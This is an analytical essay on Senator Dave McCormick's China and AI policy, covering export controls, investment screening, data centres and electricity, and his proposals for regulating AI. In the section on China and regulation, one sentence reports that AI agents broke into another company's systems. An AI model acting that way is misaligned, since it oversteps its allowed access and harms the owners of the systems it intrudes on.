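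In his office's *Barr FIGHT China Act Will Make Trump's America First Investment Policy Permanent* (2025), Representative Andy Barr, who led the bill in the House, called it the strongest set of sanctions on China that Congress had ever passed. This is generous, because much of the law repeats what the Treasury was already doing, and the Treasury has until March 2027 to write the new rules. The law mainly makes the restrictions harder to undo, since any president could have cancelled Biden's order with a signature. McCormick welcomed the law as "commonsense legislation". It achieves most of what he asked for in 2023, though Cornyn and Casey did more to bring it about.

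McCormick has led some narrower bills on Chinese finance. He and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed a moratorium on brokers and investment advisers linked to China. Office of Sen. Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick & Fetterman Introduce Legislation to Target PRC Financial Firms* justifies it partly by the two countries' unequal rules for financial firms. In September 2025 McCormick introduced a bill to make investment screening a priority in the review of America's trade agreement with Canada and Mexico (Office of Sen. Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Cortez Masto Introduce Legislation to Protect the USMCA* (2025)). This follows his fifth step, because a Chinese company that can't buy an American supplier may be able to buy a Canadian one.

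### Export controls, from the Commerce Department to the H200

McCormick has dealt with export controls for longer than any other tool in the book. He began pushing for tougher controls while at the Commerce Department, and in the excerpt he describes the result as "incremental progress".

The Commerce Department's record supports this modest description. In July 2006, while McCormick was in charge, the department proposed requiring licences for a list of ordinary commercial goods when the exporter knew that the Chinese military would use them. The same proposal would have let approved civilian customers in China buy some controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The department adopted both parts in June 2007, after shortening the list. Tightening controls on military use while easing civilian trade was roughly the Bush administration's position.

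In the 2020 paper *Economic Might, National Security, and the Future of American Statecraft*, McCormick and his co-authors warned that controls imposed by the United States alone often hurt American companies and allies' leading companies as well as the intended targets. A chipmaker that loses its Chinese customers has less money for research, and China may respond by building a rival industry. They wanted Washington to act with other countries that make the same technology while supporting American chip companies. They also criticised the government as inconsistent because it had put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and then issued waivers so that American chipmakers could keep selling to it.

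The book excerpt doesn't repeat the warning about costs. McCormick presents his early push for controls as an effort Washington should have joined sooner, and he describes allies mainly as partners in innovation.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to "approved customers" in China. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Nvidia had previously sold China weaker versions of its chips, designed to comply with American controls. A group of Democratic senators said the H200 was far better than anything China could make, according to California Insider's *Senators Oppose Trump's Greenlight of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*.

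McCormick publicly disagreed with the decision that week. "I'm concerned," he said at an Aspen Institute event, according to Griffing in *‘I’m Concerned’: Republican Senator Breaks With Trump Sending NVIDIA Chips to China*. He had discussed the matter several times with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and understood the argument to be that supplying American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. He didn't believe this because he thought China would do everything it could to become independent whatever America sold, so the sales would more likely speed up its progress in AI. He added that he still wanted to hear more and was open to persuasion.

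Huang argues, as McCormick had about natural gas, that selling a product makes the buyer dependent on it. McCormick is right to treat chips differently. China can use an H200 to train AI models for years while its engineers work on a replacement, so it gains from the purchase even if it never becomes dependent. The worry about research money is also weak in Nvidia's case, since H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The worry is more serious for American makers of chipmaking machines, some of which earned more than a third of their revenue in China in 2024.

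McCormick told the Aspen audience that he was an original co-sponsor of two bills to slow such sales. According to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, the GAIN AI Act would stop companies from exporting advanced chips to China while American buyers were still waiting for them. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version, which kept the investment law. The SAFE Chips Act would make the Commerce Department refuse export licences for the best chips for 30 months.

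McCormick then introduced a bill of his own, the Remote Access Security Act, with the Democrat Ron Wyden on 17 December 2025. Export controls cover the sale of a chip but don't clearly cover renting one over the internet, so a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can still use them through a data centre in another country. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access too. Office of Sen. Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists uses that might justify requiring a licence, such as training AI models that could help make weapons of mass destruction or carry out automated cyberattacks.

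The House passed its own version in January 2026, which left the Senate to act. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the change could disrupt cloud companies, which have worked for nearly 20 years on the understanding that selling computing power isn't an export. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the aim but finds that McCormick's text defines cloud services too narrowly. The loophole is real, and Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, on which McCormick sits, was still complaining at a hearing on 3 December 2026 about Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

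It is too early to know how much harm the H200 decision did. Roll Call reported in September 2026 that Nvidia said its Chinese licences hadn't attracted much interest. That fits McCormick's view that China is determined to use its own chips, but it also means that the sales he feared were small at first. By November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks alleged that the government had approved exports of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, including to companies with reported military ties (IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026)). Even if it had, some of those exports may not have been completed.

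Other senators have led the main chip bills of 2026. One of these bills, from Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, addresses the problem that McCormick and his co-authors raised in 2020. It would have American officials try to persuade allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies. McCormick's essay called for cooperation with allies, and this bill would seek it partly through that threat. Roll Call reports that the Dutch government objects on behalf of ASML, which makes some of the most important machines.

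### McCormick's own record on China

Critics can use McCormick's earlier statements about China against him. In 2007, as a Bush administration official, he said in a speech in Beijing, "When China succeeds, the United States succeeds," and credited China's economic development with much of the strength of the two countries' economic relationship. In 2023 he wrote that he had given an early warning in those years, while most of Washington was "salivating" over the Chinese market.

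The second criticism is that Bridgewater expanded its business in China while McCormick, its sole chief executive, was writing about the Chinese threat. By November 2021, when he had already begun *Superpower in Peril*, the company had raised 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) for a private fund there. Trump attacked McCormick over the connection at a rally shortly before the 2022 primary, saying that his company "managed money for communist China". When Intercontinental Exchange played McCormick the clip and asked what Trump had got wrong, he talked about Trump's endorsement of Oz and his own status as a political outsider, but didn't address the charge about China.

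A better defence of the fund is that it took money from investors inside China and invested it there, so it didn't send American savings to Chinese companies. By the logic of the concentric circles, managing money for Chinese clients is closer to selling them motorcycle racks than to funding a military AI company. But Bridgewater also held shares in Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba for its other clients, and McCormick's third step is broad enough that it might cover some of those investments. In the 2020 essay, written while he ran Bridgewater, he and his co-authors suggested that the government might restrict portfolio investment (the purchase of shares and bonds) only "in extreme cases".

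McCormick's reply rests partly on his disagreement with Ray Dalio about China's motives, though he told Intercontinental Exchange that they "more or less" agreed that America and China were in conflict over trade, technology and geopolitics. In late 2021 he openly rebuked Dalio on company calls for defending China's human rights policies. The rebuke is evidence that they disagreed, but McCormick was considering a Senate race at the time and had a political reason to distance himself from Dalio.

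McCormick also points to his early warnings and says he saw China as an emerging threat as early as 2005. His June 2006 speech near Pittsburgh partly supports this. His figure of 90 per cent for stolen software was close to the software industry's estimate of 86 per cent for 2005. But by his account, the speech was about piracy and its cost to American innovators. One can object to piracy and still think China's growth is good for America, and his 2007 speech suggests that he thought both. He admitted to Intercontinental Exchange that he hadn't foreseen how successful China would become as a "techno-authoritarian" power.

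Most likely, McCormick supported trade with China in the 2000s while worrying about theft and military sales, then became much more hostile as China grew stronger under Xi Jinping. Many American officials changed their views in the same way. Some of his complaints have hardly changed. In the Bush administration he pressed China to let its currency rise, and LegiPlex's *David McCormick 2025-2026 Regular Session* lists a China Exchange Rate Transparency Act that he introduced in June 2025.

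## Data and AI, from the book to the Senate

The last of the three races in the Renewal Agenda is for data. McCormick prefers to compare data to sunshine rather than to oil, the more common comparison. He explained to Intercontinental Exchange that data is non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A hospital's scans can train one company's cancer detector and then ten more, whereas a barrel of oil can heat a house only once. Ruth Porat, then finance chief of Google's parent company, had also compared data to sunshine in 2019.

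Unlike sunshine, data can be kept from others, and companies lock theirs up because a rival could use a copy as well as they can. A country can therefore hold a great deal of data and get little good from it, which is the best reason for government to encourage sharing. Data is also an odd thing to race for because it is non-rival. Americans would still have their database if China copied it, though they might lose their privacy and their head start.

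McCormick thinks China's authoritarian system gives it an enormous advantage, because the state can collect and use data in ways he wouldn't want Americans to copy. He told Intercontinental Exchange that China has a plan for data and America doesn't. He complained that American law protects privacy too weakly, gives too little guidance on sharing data for innovation, and doesn't hold social media companies properly liable.

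McCormick's point about China's data advantage is strong for surveillance but much weaker for chatbots, the kind of AI that became most important after he wrote the book. China's government runs a vast network of cameras, and companies with police contracts can use the footage to improve facial recognition software that they also sell to private customers. But chatbots learn mostly from text on the public internet, which American companies can collect as easily as Chinese ones.

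The American Spectator quotes the two principles of McCormick's data strategy. The first is to set clear rules at home, deal with China's abuse of America's open market, and confront "the corrosive power of the keepers of most data, Big Tech". The second is to build a trusted network of countries that lets data flow freely, protects privacy and offers an alternative to China's "techno-authoritarian vision".

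The network would depend on American domestic rules. In 2015 and again in 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States, largely because American law gave Europeans too little protection from US surveillance. Rules for Big Tech wouldn't resolve that complaint, because it was about intelligence agencies.

Washington has made more progress on keeping data from China than on the network. In October 2023, the Biden administration dropped the U.S. demand for free data flows in talks at the World Trade Organization. In April 2024, Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries. Both decisions came before McCormick joined the Senate.

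### AI before the Senate

McCormick had written about AI before the book, in the 2020 essay *Economic Might, National Security, and the Future of American Statecraft*, which he co-wrote. The essay argued that the United States still led in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples. It warned that this lead was "not guaranteed" and that whichever country led would set the technology's standards. It called on the government to create more open datasets, widen access to cloud computing, and give university researchers more data and computing power. It also saw opportunities to work with allies on AI, as on 5G.

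The National Science Foundation began a pilot programme of this kind in January 2024, giving researchers access to computers and datasets. Its budget is tiny compared with what private companies spend, but it helps researchers who can't afford to rent thousands of chips.

The book seems to give AI a modest place, judging by reviews and what McCormick said while promoting it. Allen's review in the Washington Examiner lists AI sixth among eight fields, after space, robotics, energy, the environment and biotechnology. The American Spectator's reviewer doesn't mention it. McCormick brought it up only once with Intercontinental Exchange, when he complained about American venture capital going to Chinese AI companies. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he saw AI as a danger in itself or as a large user of electricity.

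Timing explains much of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months before the book came out, and GPT-4 on the day of publication. Few policy books finished in 2022 gave AI the importance it had a year later.

### Electricity and data centres

By 2026 McCormick thought AI might be the most transformative development in human history, and he had come to see the supply of electricity as the main obstacle to American leadership in it. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are warehouses full of computers, and a large data centre can use as much power as a city.

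*Powering the AI Revolution From Pennsylvania* puts technology companies' spending on data centres and AI infrastructure at nearly $450 billion in 2025 and perhaps $700 billion in 2026. McCormick compares this with building the interstate highways, though the federal government paid for about 90 per cent of the interstates and private companies are paying for most of the data centres. The companies invested without a first-loss fund, and were short of power and permits rather than money.

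He is right to worry about electricity supply, because China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster.

On 15 July 2025, McCormick and his wife, Dina Powell McCormick, hosted the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that he and Trump used the summit to announce $90 billion of investment in AI, energy and data centres. McCormick later put the total at $92 billion and tens of thousands of jobs. These were pledges, and not all of them were for Pennsylvania. Google's $25 billion, for example, was for the state grid operator's whole region, which covers all or part of 13 states.

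Stephenie Scialabba, the head of the state legislature's AI task force, told Spotlight PA that Pennsylvania had to act within a year or two or risk losing the companies to other states. That is a good reason for a Pennsylvania politician to hurry, but it has little to do with China, because a data centre built in Pennsylvania instead of Ohio doesn't add to America's total.

In *What Wasn't Discussed at Pennsylvania's AI Summit*, Quigley objected that nobody had planned for data centres' water use. He warned that they could soon consume more water than the state's oil and gas industry, and noted that 3.5 million Pennsylvanians rely on private wells. He also doubted that the economic benefits would go far beyond construction jobs.

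Opposition to AI data centres had spread widely by July 2026, when McCormick gave his main speech on AI. In the text from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, he counted more than 300 local bans and cited a finding that 74 per cent of Pennsylvania voters would oppose an AI data centre in their community. He put much of the blame on the industry, saying developers had bought land through shell companies, sent lawyers to hearings and hidden basic facts about power and water.

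McCormick proposed a "covenant" between companies and communities. Developers would pay for their own power and transmission and stop seeking tax breaks. They would also use efficient cooling, hire locally and publish their plans early enough for residents to change them. As MyChesCo's *McCormick Presses AI Buildout With Worker, Data Center Rules* points out, he gave no general rule for when a project's local drawbacks outweigh its benefits. He left that decision to local officials, but warned them that they could lose investment and jobs by rejecting projects reflexively.

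The promise about power is the hardest to keep. Pennsylvania's grid operator holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year, and the price in the July 2024 auction was about nine times the previous one. Expected demand from data centres was a major cause. A developer can pay for every wire to its own building and still push up that price for everyone else. New supply helps, and McCormick's best examples are the planned gas plants at Homer City and Shippingport. He said each would power data centres and also add a gigawatt to the public grid.

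The politics of data centres soon became harder. Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who had joined the announcements at the 2025 summit, signed an order in August 2026 restricting data centres in the state, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fetterman rejects data center and AI 'doomsdaying' after Shapiro executive order*. The same month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) blamed data centres for part of a 20 per cent rise in Pennsylvania electric bills since 2024. It also warned of a conflict of interest involving McCormick's wife, who in January had become president of Meta, one of the largest builders of data centres. His household stands to gain if the building continues, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

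McCormick kept making the case in the autumn. In October he discussed data centres and the free market on Trey Gowdy's podcast, according to *Winning the AI Race* (Mikan, 2026). In late November the Senate passed a bill to speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects and limit later lawsuits against them. The House had yet to vote on it. On 1 December he told Fox News Radio's *This Is The Single Best Thing We Can Do For Our Economy* (2026) that some permits take three to five years, and that investors need to know a project won't be stopped after it has been approved. The bill covers solar panels as well as fossil fuels, and he wants the market to choose between them. This is close to the book's ideal of government clearing the way for private capital without picking winners.

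### "How to Regulate AI"

McCormick has also begun to talk about the dangers of AI itself, as in Axios' *AI's revolution comes with risks, Sen. McCormick says* (April 2026). In the July speech he admitted he didn't understand AI as well as he should, although he spent more time on it than many other senators. On 1 October 2026 he and his Democratic colleague Fetterman published "How to Regulate AI" in The Free Press.

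Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Senators team up on 'how to regulate AI'* (2026) quotes the three "inescapable realities" on which they base their approach:

1. The AI revolution is inevitable.
2. The stakes of the race with China are existential.
3. People's understanding of the technology is limited.

The first is debatable. Some kind of AI revolution may be inevitable, but its speed depends on chips, money and law. McCormick's own bill to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips is based on the assumption that a government can slow AI development, at least in another country.

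The second and third are in tension, because a race is a reason to hurry and ignorance is a reason for care. The senators respond that AI, like a car, needs a brake and seat belts as well as a gas pedal. They call children and workers the "uncompromisables" and want national safeguards for children, such as minimum ages for using AI. McCormick had gone further in July, when he called for barring children under 16 from social media and abolishing AI models that groom, sexualise or deceive minors.

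The two senators want training for workers. Both grew up in Pennsylvania towns that globalisation damaged. In the July speech, McCormick described the carpet mill in Bloomsburg, which employed 2,000 people before the cuts. The senators say early data suggest that AI creates jobs, especially for blue-collar workers. In July, McCormick cited as evidence that the companies investing most in AI were adding staff. This evidence is weak, because growing companies can afford to invest more in anything, and it leaves out jobs lost at their competitors. Many of the blue-collar jobs are in construction and will end when the data centres are finished.

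They also say that all Americans should own a stake in the wealth AI creates. In July, McCormick said that the richest 1 per cent own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the bottom half own 2.5 per cent. He suggested building on the new investment accounts for children, into which the government puts $1,000 for each American born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7 per cent a year, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, but a 50-year-old who loses a job to AI would get nothing. McCormick conceded that the problem needed something bigger and asked his audience for ideas.

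The two senators disagreed little about data centres. Fetterman had already attacked the reaction against them as "political pandering and hyperbole" when Shapiro signed his order.

A few days before the article appeared, Trump hosted AI companies at the White House. They agreed to a voluntary accord under which internal and outside reviewers would assess the safety of new models. Fetterman and McCormick called the accord a "positive starting point" and wrote that more would be needed. The passages that the Williamsport Sun-Gazette quotes are clearer about what the senators want to protect than about who would enforce those protections.

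McCormick had been more specific in the July speech. He opposed a comprehensive rulebook for AI because too much is changing, and he wanted any review of new models to be quick and light. He made an exception for models that pose credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks, which he said require "extraordinary scrutiny". He suggested setting standards through a body like FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Most stockbrokers have to join FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. McCormick didn't say whether AI companies would have to join his version. If they could stay out, it would add little to the White House accord.

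### Does the race with China rule out regulation?

Critics think politicians and companies use China as an excuse. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, accuses Trump of this and says Trump's China argument "makes no sense upon close scrutiny". He wants Congress to start now with small, concrete rules against existing harms, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud, and he thinks companies that call for a slowdown should slow down themselves. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* similarly accuses the industry of playing down the harm its products do while warning that safety rules will hand the lead to China.

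China's own regulation supports the critics to some extent. Since August 2023 its government has required many companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Much of this is censorship, but it still burdens companies, and China has remained competitive. Some American rules would also barely slow AI development. For example, a ban on chatbots that groom children wouldn't delay a model that designs drugs or finds flaws in software.

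McCormick answers that losing to China would give Beijing military, economic and technological supremacy, so the country can't wait until it understands AI fully. He also points out that Chinese and Russian media warn Americans about data centres' water use and power bills while Beijing cuts the cost of power for its own AI facilities. That is a reason to check where such warnings come from, but it doesn't make them false. McCormick takes the worries about bills and water seriously enough to build his covenant around them.

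He also doesn't cite competition with China as a reason to reject all regulation, so he and Barrett are closer than they sound. How close depends on how many models fall under his exception. Barrett describes AI agents made by OpenAI that hacked into another company's systems in July 2026, and a September report in which the AI company Anthropic said criminals and state-backed groups had used its models to design bombs and pathogens. If the strongest models already pose credible cyber and biological risks, the exception covers the models that matter most in the race, and "swift and light" review would apply mainly to the rest.

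His position on open models is harder to defend. He wants open-weight models, which anyone can download, to remain the default in America, but he also wants to deny China America's most advanced tools. Chinese companies can download an open model as easily as American companies can, so the government can't achieve both goals for the strongest models. There are good arguments for openness, including competition and independent safety research, but McCormick would have to say which models should not be released openly.

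### What changed between the book and the Senate

| Subject | The book and earlier writing | McCormick on AI in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| China | An existential rival that leads in many technologies | Still an existential rival, with AI at the centre of the race |
| Private capital | Tax breaks and joint investment should draw it in | It has arrived, and faster permits should let it build |
| Workers | Technical training to restore social mobility | Training, because AI will eliminate some jobs |
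| Energy | Less red tape, and gas exports to China | Power for data centres, as a condition of winning |
| Big Tech | Rules for data and liability for social media | Protection for children, and openness about data centres |
| Risks from AI itself | No sign of them in the reviews or the interview | Close scrutiny of the most dangerous models |
| Data | One of three national races | Almost no role |

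McCormick's position on workers has stayed consistent, and federal policy has moved in the same direction. In 2023 he wanted to steer Pell grants towards technical training, and the tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 extended them to job training courses as short as eight weeks. On energy, he has mostly changed the reason he gives. The American Spectator reports that the book already called for cutting red tape for energy entrepreneurs, under the heading of technology.

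McCormick now puts less emphasis on skilled immigration. In the 2020 essay, he and his co-authors wrote that attracting talented foreigners was critical to innovation, and suggested issuing more H-1B visas. He didn't mention immigration in the July speech, although American AI companies rely heavily on researchers born abroad. He also didn't return to the idea of public datasets and computing for universities.

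The data race has faded most from McCormick's argument. In the text of his July speech, the word "data" appears only in the phrase "data center". Chips and electricity turned out to be scarcer than data, and they are easier for a senator to legislate about. But his proposed government crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, belongs to the old argument about data. Those answers are also non-rival, so if a Chinese competitor distils an American company's model, the company still has it, but may lose much of the lead it spent billions of dollars to build.
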